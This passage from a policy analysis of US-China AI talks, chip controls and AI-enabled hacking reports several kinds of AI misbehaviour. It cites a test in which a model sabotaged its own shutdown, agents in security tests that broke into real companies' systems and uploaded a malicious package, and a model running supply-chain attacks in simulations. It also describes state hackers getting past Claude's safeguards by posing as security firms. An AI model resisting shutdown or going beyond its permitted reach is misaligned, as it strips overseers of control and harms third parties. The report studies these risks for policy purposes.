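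Chinese scholars also differ in how much they expect. Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, doubted that the two countries could easily become partners in AI but said they shared a duty not to add to systemic risk. Zhou Bo, another Tsinghua researcher, hoped for common rules and a crisis channel with clear conditions for using it. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan expected little beyond a statement of principles and thought that concrete joint steps might need "some accident or crisis" first. The September agreement on an incident channel went somewhat further than Jiang had predicted. By November, Zhang Yue judged in a Yicai Global opinion article, *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026), that the two countries had made more progress than expected that year.

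Other commentators think the United States is using safety to slow China down. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong province, told readers in July to expect "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no American concessions on technology. Chen thought that Trump wanted a success before the November midterm elections and that American negotiators wanted global rules that would keep other countries permanently behind. The September texts include no means of enforcement, as Chen predicted. The theory about the elections looks weaker, because Trump met Xi again about two weeks after the vote, although Ng found the disputes over AI chips and export controls still unresolved.

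State media often express the same suspicion, but their commentaries are not policy. Global Times publishes both official ministry briefings and its own opinion pieces. One opinion piece, on 26 July, argued that the United States no longer expected to eliminate China from the AI race and was trying to prolong its lead as long as possible. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a global slowdown in AI development and tighter limits on China's access to chip-making equipment. State media denounced the proposed slowdown as a ploy to delay China. The foreign ministry's spokesman was more guarded and criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

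The Chinese government is sometimes more openly critical. NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) reported that it had accused the United States of using a "Cold War playbook" to hold back Chinese AI. The Chinese government attended the New York session that same month despite its suspicion of American motives.

### Whether safety talks are a route to chips

Critics in the United States suspect that the Chinese government's real aim is relief from chip controls. Fudan's scholars report a related charge from American hawks that China joins AI talks to delay the separation of the two countries' technology and gain time to catch up. The suspicion about chip controls has a factual basis, since China has often asked the United States to ease semiconductor controls as a condition for discussing AI, according to ChinaTechNews. The Fudan scholars also describe chips as a test of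 sincerity, which will not reassure these critics.

Chinese writers reply that their country will not accept chips on just any terms and needs them less than before. Nvidia had delivered no H200s to Chinese companies by late May, despite the American approvals. The Fudan researchers attribute this partly to uncertainty over American licences and partly to China's own caution about depending on a foreign supplier. They add that Chinese-made chips accounted for more than 41 percent of AI accelerator shipments in China in 2025. An unnamed government adviser cited by ChinaTechNews says the Chinese government may no longer feel the need to link AI talks to chip supplies, because Chinese companies have released so many impressive models since April.

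This answers only part of the charge. The delay over the H200 suggests that Chinese leaders disliked the conditions and feared dependence, but they could still want the United States to lift its controls on better chips and on the machines that make them. Lee notes that China's leading AI companies want more computing power, especially for work that domestic chips cannot yet handle. Security officials oppose long-term reliance on American chips, so the government may be divided over how much relief from the controls to seek.

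Chinese officials can want chips and still fear hacking or runaway agents. A more useful test of that fear is whether they will discuss those dangers without getting anything on chips in return, as they apparently did in New York. The November session, still unconfirmed, would have been a harder test because it was due during new friction over American chip restrictions.

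## The case for relying on defence and a technical lead

Sceptics in the United States would not rely on talks with China to keep the country safe, even if the talks went well. They want American companies to stay well ahead in AI, and they want the government to keep advanced chips and models away from Chinese rivals and to harden American networks against attack. Members of Congress, former officials and scholars have made this case in articles, letters and testimony since late 2025.

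### Promises that are hard to check

The Chinese government is itself behind some of the attacks that worry Americans. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), written for a Virginia think tank, gives a recent example. In November 2025, less than four months after China's premier proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, Anthropic disclosed that hackers sponsored by the Chinese state had used one of the company's coding tools for espionage. A government that orders such attacks has little reason to help stop them, although it might still want help against criminals and accidents.

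Even a sincere promise would be difficult to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they have no similar way to check an AI model that can draft both a legal brief and a fraudulent email. *AI Dialogue with China*, an article from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, says that a research programme that obeyed a treaty would look the same from outside as one that broke it.

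Sceptics conclude that an agreement with equal terms would restrain America more than China. Dodge and Hochberg expect American companies to obey a treaty because the law would compel them, and Communist Party officials to make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, has a similar view of the trade truce. He told a conference held by Kharon, a sanctions-risk research company, that the Chinese often "don't live up to their commitments". The two countries' 2015 agreement on commercial hacking is a closer precedent, though a disputed one.

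The R Street Institute cites two older treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships. By the time Japan left the system in 1934, the other countries had spent years planning their navies around those limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest germ-weapons programmes in history. The Soviet case is closer to AI because the cheating was hidden. But the United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so it gave up little by signing the convention.

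These precedents are evidence against treaties that limit what a country may build. The AI Dialogue and the incident channel impose no such limits, so China would gain little by cheating on them. Sceptics who oppose even such modest talks need to show that talking itself does harm.

### Talks as a lever against chip controls

Supporters of this approach worry most that talks will create pressure to relax controls on chips. McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Chinese government sees safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. He cites the Geneva meeting, to which the Chinese government sent diplomats who complained about export controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives much the same account in an article that supports talks.

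Before the May summit, two China analysts, Singleton and Fedasiuk, warned that the United States could lose a long-term advantage once chip export controls became "transactional at the negotiating table", according to FDD Action's *Secure Line Readout* (2026). Some experts would bargain over the controls. Sebastian Mallaby, who works at the same think tank as McGuire, called them "an act of aggression" and suggested loosening them in return for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. However, the main supporters of narrow cooperation want to keep chips out of the talks.

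Trade diplomacy has already led the United States to hold back on security measures. In December 2025 the Trump administration paused plans to sanction China over Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against American telecom networks, because officials feared endangering the trade deal, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*. Kharon noted that the trade truce also paused a planned expansion of export controls. Neither concession was made for AI safety, but the same negotiators lead the AI Dialogue and the trade consultations, so a similar trade-off is plausible.

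The record since May gives the sceptics less support, because the talks have so far not stopped the United States from tightening its chip controls. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the two sides had not discussed chip controls at the Beijing summit. A rule further restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

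Kuo Yu-jen, a scholar in Taiwan quoted in the same article, thinks the summits achieved Xi's goal, which was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". Delay helps China mainly if American officials put off other measures while they talk, as they did over Salt Typhoon.

### Export controls

The sceptics' main alternative to talks is to widen the American lead. In May, McGuire estimated it at eight months and thought much tighter export controls could extend it to 18 or 24 months. He also says AI models double in capability every four months. At that rate, extending the lead from eight months to 24 would increase the American advantage from fourfold to 64-fold. The real advantage would probably be smaller, because a country that is behind can copy methods and learn from the leader's products.

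This hope rests on computing power. McGuire expected China to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told Moolenaar's committee in April that giving China the best chips was like "selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race", according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). David Feith, a former State Department and National Security Council official, also defended the export controls before a Senate committee in June. In *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), he called them important to preserving American technological, economic and security advantages.

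The export controls have gaps, however. In March 2026 the Justice Department announced a smuggling case involving $2.5 billion of goods, which would be the largest export-control violation in American history, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (2026). Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries' data centres without importing any. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that Western control over key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years, but think reaching ten would require much stricter enforcement. They say Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the part of their article that contains these estimates.

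Congress and the administration have been trying to close the gaps. FDD Action describes a bill, the MATCH Act, that targets chip-making machines already in China. If enforced, it could make Huawei's stock of them obsolete within a few years. In June the administration blocked sales of controlled chips to Chinese companies outside mainland China, according to the House Select Committee on China (2026). The Commerce Department followed in November with a licensing rule for data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, as Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reported. But in January the administration had approved the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

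### Distillation

Chip controls do not stop a company from using a rival's finished model to train its own, a practice called distillation. The Next Web reported that on 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Moolenaar calls the practice theft. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in a package of export-control bills, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*.

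It is uncertain how much of China's progress is due to distillation. Reuters reported in November that an unnamed American official considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, chip controls alone cannot protect the lead. American companies would also have to limit or monitor who uses their models, which is hard when they sell them around the world.

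The dispute has made contact between the two countries harder. In July, as the US government accused Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's models, Chinese technology companies refused to meet visiting advisers to Congress, according to *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026). In August a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster demanded that the United States first prove its own AI companies followed the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) presents this as a condition for "substantive" talks.

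Scholars at CISS, Tsinghua University's security centre, describe a cycle of retaliation that could undermine the dialogue. They mention that Alibaba banned internal use of Anthropic's Claude after a Chinese government database reported a backdoor in the model. The dispute did not end official contact, since the New York session went ahead less than two weeks after the agencies' accusation, but it may have made the participants less willing to share details of how their models work.

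### Defence at home

Hardening networks is the sceptics' proposal that depends least on China. Repairing a software flaw stops a Chinese spy, a criminal or a runaway AI agent from exploiting it, even if the defender doesn't know who is attacking. Bessent's work with the largest American banks on patching their systems is an example. Supporters of talks also want this kind of defence.

Other measures target Chinese equipment and software. Moolenaar welcomed a Federal Communications Commission decision that he said would help exclude Chinese routers from critical infrastructure (House Select Committee on China, 2026). He also wants agencies to act against Chinese industrial robots, networked sensors and power-grid equipment. In July Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, urged broader limits on government contractors' use of Chinese AI models (IANS, *US senator warns against Chinese AI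 models*).

The administration's cyber strategy, by contrast, prioritises deterrence through offensive operations. CSIS notes that the strategy does not name China as a priority threat, even though American intelligence agencies call it the most active one. After the May summit, Trump said of Chinese hacking that "what they do, we do too", which weakens the claim that only one of the two governments carries out attacks.

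### Trump's objections to guardrails and global rules

Trump shares the sceptics' faith in a technical lead but also opposes most regulation of AI, American or international. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to the Associated Press' *Trump rejects new AI guardrails* (2026). Eight days later he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. He added that his government would watch AI closely through the Justice Department, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

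Trump's description of China's aims changed within days. On 24 September he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Two days later he said the Chinese side wanted to "stop our progress". He said he would "rather not integrate" the two countries' work on AI because the United States was ahead, according to Reuters' *Trump says he does not want to 'integrate' with China on AI* (2026). In November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but he still opposed "any form of robust regulation", Business Standard reported.

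Dodge and Hochberg argue more fully against global rules. They expect the organisation that China proposed in 2025 to spread technology to China and its allies while regulation slows the leading country. They cite as a precedent Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology, some of which later helped countries build weapons. This is a reasonable warning about schemes for sharing technology, but it applies less to rules that only require countries to report accidents.

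### Whether to talk at all

Few prominent sceptics oppose all contact. Dodge and Hochberg come closest, saying that the necessary policies "will not involve" the cooperation of America's adversaries. Others would accept talks but expect little from them, and McGuire thinks a dialogue could build relationships for later negotiations. The R Street Institute favours dialogue more and warns only against formal limits, though it doubts that the Treasury should set technical norms for AI.

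| | Talks with China | Binding limits on AI | Chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge and Hochberg | See no role for cooperation | Oppose | Tighten throughout the supply chain |
| McGuire | Would hold narrow talks on safety | Considers an effective agreement unattainable for now | Tighten, and keep out of the talks |
| R Street Institute | Favours regular talks and a crisis channel | Opposes | Not discussed |
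| Trump | Agreed to the AI Dialogue and incident channel | Opposes | Allowed some sales, then tightened |

The disagreement does not follow party lines. James Lankford, a Republican senator from Oklahoma, told Semafor in May that he supported the administration's plan for talks, while the Democrat Richard Blumenthal was "very wary" of them.

### Accidents, criminals and copied models

One objection is that a lead over China does not protect the United States from dangers that come from elsewhere. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, said in November that the Chinese Communist Party did not want rogue AI agents in its water systems "any more than we do", according to *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress* (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026). The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July came from OpenAI, a leading American company, so the American lead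 did not prevent that accident.

Trump has replied that winning the race would itself help to address AI's risks (AsiaOne, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Anthropic explained how that might work in a policy memo in May. If Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release products sooner and spend less time making them safe. A comfortable lead would therefore leave more time for testing. Anthropic would also gain commercially from weaker Chinese rivals. The extra time helps only if companies spend it on safety, but Dodge and Hochberg recommend "going as quickly as possible". Their article also describes a 2025 test in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when nobody had told it to allow shutdown.

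A lead could also delay the spread of dangerous open-weight models. Since almost all Chinese models are open-weight, tighter chip controls might make criminals wait longer for a free model with advanced hacking skills. Defenders could use that time to repair their systems. But the controls cannot recall models that people have already downloaded, and they do not apply to American open-weight models.

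McGuire accepts much of the objection, including the danger that a non-state actor could use AI to develop a biological weapon. But he argues that the Chinese government cares more about falling further behind than about this danger. In his view, a large and growing American lead would make China want to negotiate limits on American AI, and China would comply with an agreement for fear that superior American models would detect cheating.

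China's nuclear policy is evidence against that prediction. For decades China refused to negotiate limits, even though the United States had a far larger arsenal. McGuire himself cites China's resistance to arms control. According to Domino Theory, Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at DGA Group, said in May that an American strategy of denial would make technical safety talks "harder, not easier". The Chinese companies' refusal to meet the congressional advisers fits Triolo's view, but the New York session shows that pressure and official talks can coexist.

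### What would have to be true

The sceptics' case depends on export controls preserving a substantial lead. China's shortage of computing power supports this, but Bloomberg Intelligence found that the gap in benchmark scores narrowed sharply during 2026. Sceptics can attribute the narrowing to smuggling and distillation, but then their case also requires the United States to be able to stop both. A lead must also make Americans safer, which it will do only if companies use the extra time for testing and operators of hospitals, water systems and power grids repair flaws before attackers find them.

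The case against holding any talks also depends on the claim that even a dialogue without binding limits would lead the United States to make important concessions, such as weakening chip controls or delaying sanctions. The pause in sanctions over Salt Typhoon shows that trade talks can lead to such concessions. No comparable concession from the AI Dialogue is publicly known so far.

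## Does AI-enabled hacking threaten both countries?

American officials reportedly put AI-directed cyberattacks at the top of their list for the September summit (Stan, 2026, *What the US-China AI talks are really about*, citing Nikkei Asia). Supporters and critics of joint measures also disagree most directly about hacking. Supporters think AI is giving dangerous skills to people neither government controls, and critics reply that the Chinese government is behind some of the attacks. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports both claims. Criminals and runaway AI agents can hurt either country, though public evidence of harm inside China is thin. Spying and preparations for sabotage are mostly things the two governments do to each other.

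### How AI changes hacking

An intruder has to find a weakness in a system, get in, look around, and steal something or cause damage. Skilled people used to do most of this by hand, so even a well-funded team could attack only a few targets at a time. An AI model that reads and writes code well can now do much of the work at every stage, and one operator can run many copies of it against different targets at once.

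AI also lowers the skill an attacker needs. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that technical skill no longer separated the most dangerous users from the rest. A better sign of danger was how well a user got AI agents to work together on a long task.

Agents can also go beyond what their operator wanted. A person hired to test one company's network knows roughly where the job ends, but an agent given the same task may go through another company's computer if that helps it reach its goal.

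In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects hostile groups to have the same aims as before, but to use AI to work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale.

Defenders need the same abilities as attackers, because someone has to find a flaw before anyone can repair it. A model that can find a flaw for a thief can also find it for the software's maker. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, said in November that large software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the volunteers and companies who maintain the core of Linux, an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, had repaired more than a thousand flaws in a month.

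AI models' safeguards can hinder defenders, because a request to examine a flaw looks much the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. Many defenders found that the leading models refused to help them, and in August OpenAI gave vetted security teams a model that refuses fewer requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

Defenders cannot yet use AI as readily as attackers, as David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September. This is probably because an attacker loses little if an AI agent breaks something, while a hospital might have to cancel operations if an agent broke its systems. Software fixes also protect nobody until the people who run the software install them, which can take months in a factory or water plant.

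### What the models can do in tests

The best controlled evidence comes from cyber ranges, simulated networks that testers let a model attack while they record how far it gets. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has built several, including The Last Ones, which imitates a weakly defended company with about 20 computers. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of the model that Anthropic withheld from the public, became the first model to complete the attack.

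By December the institute had a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted weaknesses. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts without human help. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

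The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result is a good measure of what someone could do with a copy of the model without safeguards against a reasonably secure but unmonitored network. The model would refuse such requests from a member of the public, and a large bank has staff who look for intruders.

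An outside company's test on real software and hardware had similar but less dramatic results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges with no planted flaws. The success rate rose from 14 percent for Sol to 63 percent for Astra on the easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on the medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top difficulty category. Since Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, the categories are only a rough guide to difficulty. OpenAI places Astra above its "Critical" threshold for hacking, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

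### Models that anyone can download

The hacking ability that criminals can get from AI depends more on the best open-weight models than on the best models overall, because the maker of an open-weight model cannot cut off a user as OpenAI can.

In July 2026, American and British government evaluators tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot, on The Last Ones. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier, had reached step 11.

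Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, closed much of the gap. On 8 December AISI reported that it had matched Claude Mythos 5, a later and still restricted version of Mythos, on AISI's new ranges. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reported that Kimi completed a full attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, but enough to put the two in the same class. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each success cost about $42. Neither model got into Zero Energy, and the networks again had no human defenders.

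In June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. Within about six months, anyone could download a model with similar skills. This is close to the usual delay. AISI finds that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its 2025 tests. The NCSC expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

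Moonshot had tried to prevent this. When announcing Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, the company said it had removed hacking-related material from the model's training while keeping its general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The British results suggest such filtering has limited effect, presumably because a model that understands software well has already learned much of what an attacker needs. But Moonshot had promised only that its open weights would not push hacking ability beyond the existing frontier, and the OpenAI models were still well ahead.

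Chinese officials have also begun to treat hacking tools as dangerous exports. In October the government proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malicious software, and restrictions on AI tools that find software flaws. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the stated reason was the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure, defence companies and core government systems. It is hard to see how such controls would work for a general-purpose model that anyone can download and that also writes ordinary code.

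Open release also helps defenders. Moonshot argues that it lets more organisations check their own software, including neglected older systems. This matters most to organisations without access to a restricted American model, including nearly all of those in China. But criminals in China can download Moonshot's Kimi as easily as criminals in the United States, so the danger reaches both countries.

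### What attackers have done with AI

Most public knowledge about attackers' use of AI comes from Anthropic, which can see what people do with its own models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

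The human operators chose the targets and approved the important decisions, such as whether to move from scouting a network to attacking it. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the remaining, tactical work. The operators got Claude to take part by pretending to work for legitimate security firms. Claude also made things up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

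The 80 to 90 percent figure describes how the work was divided and does not measure the campaign's success. Most of the targets apparently kept the intruders out, and the group relied on standard tools that security teams already knew. The campaign is stronger evidence that AI can save a state's hackers much labour than that it gives them access they could not get without it.

Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and concluded that the same way of working had spread to every kind of attacker the company investigated. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and used AI agents to rewrite its malware whenever a security product recognised it. People Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion network stole more than a terabyte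 of data from one technology provider, as well as data belonging to roughly 200 customers of another company. A lone French-speaking activist attacked 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations and got into at least 14 of them.

These attackers used Anthropic's ordinary models, not Mythos, and relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and outdated software. Better basic security would have stopped many of the attacks. The attackers were able to do serious harm without the abilities that AISI measured in December.

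The case that matters most for relations with China involves a group of Chinese speakers, two of them undergraduates, who probably live in Changsha. They targeted about 50 organisations worldwide, including several government agencies, and in one month their AI agents found more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in network equipment. Anthropic calls this an espionage operation, and some of the material the group collected matched the interests of a state, but the company does not say that any government directed it.

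According to Anthropic, the group's members carried out hands-on break-ins only against victims in China. The group's automated searches had also targeted more than a dozen Chinese companies. Although Anthropic also reports that the group took citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency, the case is the clearest public evidence that AI-assisted hackers are a problem for Chinese organisations as well as Western ones. The attackers were Chinese and used an American model, so neither country could have dealt with the case fully on its own.

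In the same report, Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi chatbot, passed live conversations with their own customers to Claude and trained on the answers, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), which drew on Reuters. Some of those conversations contained sensitive information. If true, this is distillation and a breach of customers' privacy. It belongs to the dispute over copied technology and should not count as evidence of a Chinese cyberattack, because the allegation does not involve breaking into anything.

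Individual cases cannot show whether attacks are becoming more common. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could transform hacking within months. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. At the start of November, the NCSC still saw no corresponding rise in the exploitation of flaws.

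On 24 November the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It linked the change to freely available hacking software that people combine with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The attackers exploited only old weaknesses. The two November statements are compatible if attackers have been adopting AI faster than the total number of attacks has grown. They may also mean the expected rise has begun, but a few weeks of observations from one country are not enough to establish that.

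### Agents that left their tests

In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all reached real computer systems during security tests. Martin noted that in most cases they got in by simple means, such as using passwords or keys that someone had left exposed.

Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Its testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository from which programmers download ready-made code. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and kept pursuing the task. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions.

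The OpenAI agent that got into Hugging Face's systems in July was also being tested. In August Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express.

People made the first mistake in the Anthropic cases by connecting the tests to the internet, which better isolation can prevent. It is harder to correct a model that ignores signs that it is attacking someone's real systems. AISI found related behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, which invented false identities and slipped malicious code into imitation open-source projects in 29.2 percent of simulations, none of which involved real systems (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). A model that does something harmful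 in fewer than a third of runs can easily pass a short safety test.

The known damage from these accidents was small, but a similar one could easily cross a border. Programmers in Shanghai and Seattle download code from many of the same public repositories, so a malicious package could reach both cities before anyone noticed the error. Chinese investigators who traced it to an American company would have to decide whether to believe it was an accident. The proposed incident channel is partly meant for such cases.

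### What the two governments accuse each other of

American accusations focus on two Chinese hacking campaigns. In the first, Volt Typhoon, state-sponsored hackers have established themselves inside American energy, water and communications networks. CSIS describes strong evidence of these intrusions since 2023 and notes that they have caused no outages. American officials fear that the hackers are there to cause disruption in a future conflict. The second campaign, Salt Typhoon, targeted telecom companies and may have exposed the phone data of nearly every American.

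The Chinese government denies the accusations and makes similar ones. In reports published in 2024, China's national computer virus centre claimed that American agencies had invented Volt Typhoon. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three alleged operatives of the US National Security Agency (NSA) and accused them of cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games. That October the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps China's official time, on which banks, power grids and communications depend. The American government rarely comments on such claims.

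Trump came close to confirming the general point when he said after the May summit that the two countries do the same things. He was describing a conversation with Xi, who he said had "talked about attacks that we did in China". CSIS regards the remark as a notable concession by a sitting president. But Trump did not confirm any particular Chinese accusation, and spying on a ministry is different from preparing to cut off a city's water.

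These accusations would exist without AI. Nothing public suggests that Volt Typhoon or Salt Typhoon depended on it, though it may make such campaigns larger. Attribution is also getting harder for reasons unrelated to AI. In April, according to CSIS, American, British and allied cyber agencies warned that Chinese hackers now work through large covert networks of ordinary household devices.

A dispute in the autumn over a cyberattack on French supermarkets involved both AI and the older problem of attribution. In October, attackers took control of refrigeration systems in French shops and spoiled large amounts of food. Two pro-Russian groups reportedly claimed responsibility on 4 November. Five days later, the French government blamed a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to the security company DomainTools. The Paris prosecutor's office also concluded that the attack served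 Iran, according to CBS News' *Iran behind France grocery store refrigerator and freezer hacks, prosecutor says*.

On 12 November Bessent said at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, that the attackers had used a Chinese model and that Chinese models were dangerous because they lacked guardrails. *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* (Yin, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, objected that he had given no technical evidence. Bessent could still be right, since an Iranian unit could easily have downloaded a Chinese model, but nobody outside government can check. AISI's finding that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing lends some support to his broader point about guardrails. American open-weight models pose a similar problem, because users can remove their safeguards.

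Two weeks before Bessent spoke, China's Ministry of State Security had cited the same attack to warn Chinese readers that hackers could now damage physical equipment. It advised them to use strong passwords and disconnect machines that did not need remote access. Officials in both countries therefore saw such attacks as a domestic threat. Bessent's remarks turned the attack into a dispute over whose technology was to blame.

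### Which of these dangers the two governments share

The known cases fall into four groups, and the two governments have much more reason to cooperate on some than on others.

| Kind of case | Example | Reason for the US government to cooperate | Reason for the Chinese government to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| State espionage | The 2025 campaign that used Claude | Weak: it also spies | Weak: it also spies |
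| Footholds in infrastructure | Volt Typhoon | Limited to preventing accidental damage | Limited to preventing accidental damage |
| Crime | Extortion gangs; the Changsha group | Strong | Moderate on present evidence |
| Accidents with agents | The summer 2026 test incidents | Strong | Strong |

Espionage is the least promising subject for talks. Each government benefits from its own spying and would be foolish to teach the other how to detect it. AI may make both governments less restrained, since an operation that needs fewer people is cheaper to attempt and easier to deny. AI companies can interrupt spying that uses their models, as Anthropic did in 2025, but not when a state runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

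Each government's footholds in the other country's infrastructure are a threat because it might use them. The most obvious remedy is for each government to remove its own, but neither has offered to. Both still have an interest in avoiding a blackout that nobody ordered. If a military used AI agents to keep its access to a power grid, an agent might go too far and cause an outage, and the victim would probably assume it was deliberate. Nobody has publicly documented such a case. The same mistake would be far more dangerous in a system connected with nuclear weapons.

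Crime gives the two governments a better reason to work together. Gangs can choose victims anywhere, and the NCSC's observations suggest that cheap open-weight models are already helping them. Governments are often slow to act against criminals who rob only foreigners, but many of the victims in the Changsha case were Chinese, which gives Chinese police their own reason to act. That is only one case, though, and most of the other attacks in Anthropic's report hit Western or Ukrainian targets. If that pattern is typical, Chinese officials could reasonably see AI-assisted crime as a bigger problem for the United States than for China.

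Accidents with AI agents are the clearest common danger because nobody gains from them. Chinese officials already appear to take them seriously, since the regulator has warned about loss of control and state workers are banned from using one popular agent. Most of the publicly disclosed intrusions have involved American models. But American companies may test more aggressively or disclose more, so the lack of similar Chinese reports is poor evidence that Chinese agents behave better.

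Open-weight models make all four kinds of case harder to control, but the two governments could still disagree about them. American officials can describe the problem as Chinese, since the open-weight models that did best in these tests came from Chinese companies. Chinese officials can reply that the strongest hacking models are American and that open release gives Chinese companies defensive tools. Both descriptions are incomplete, because only the delay of four to seven months keeps criminals in either country from doing what an American company can do today.

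### How much the company reports can establish

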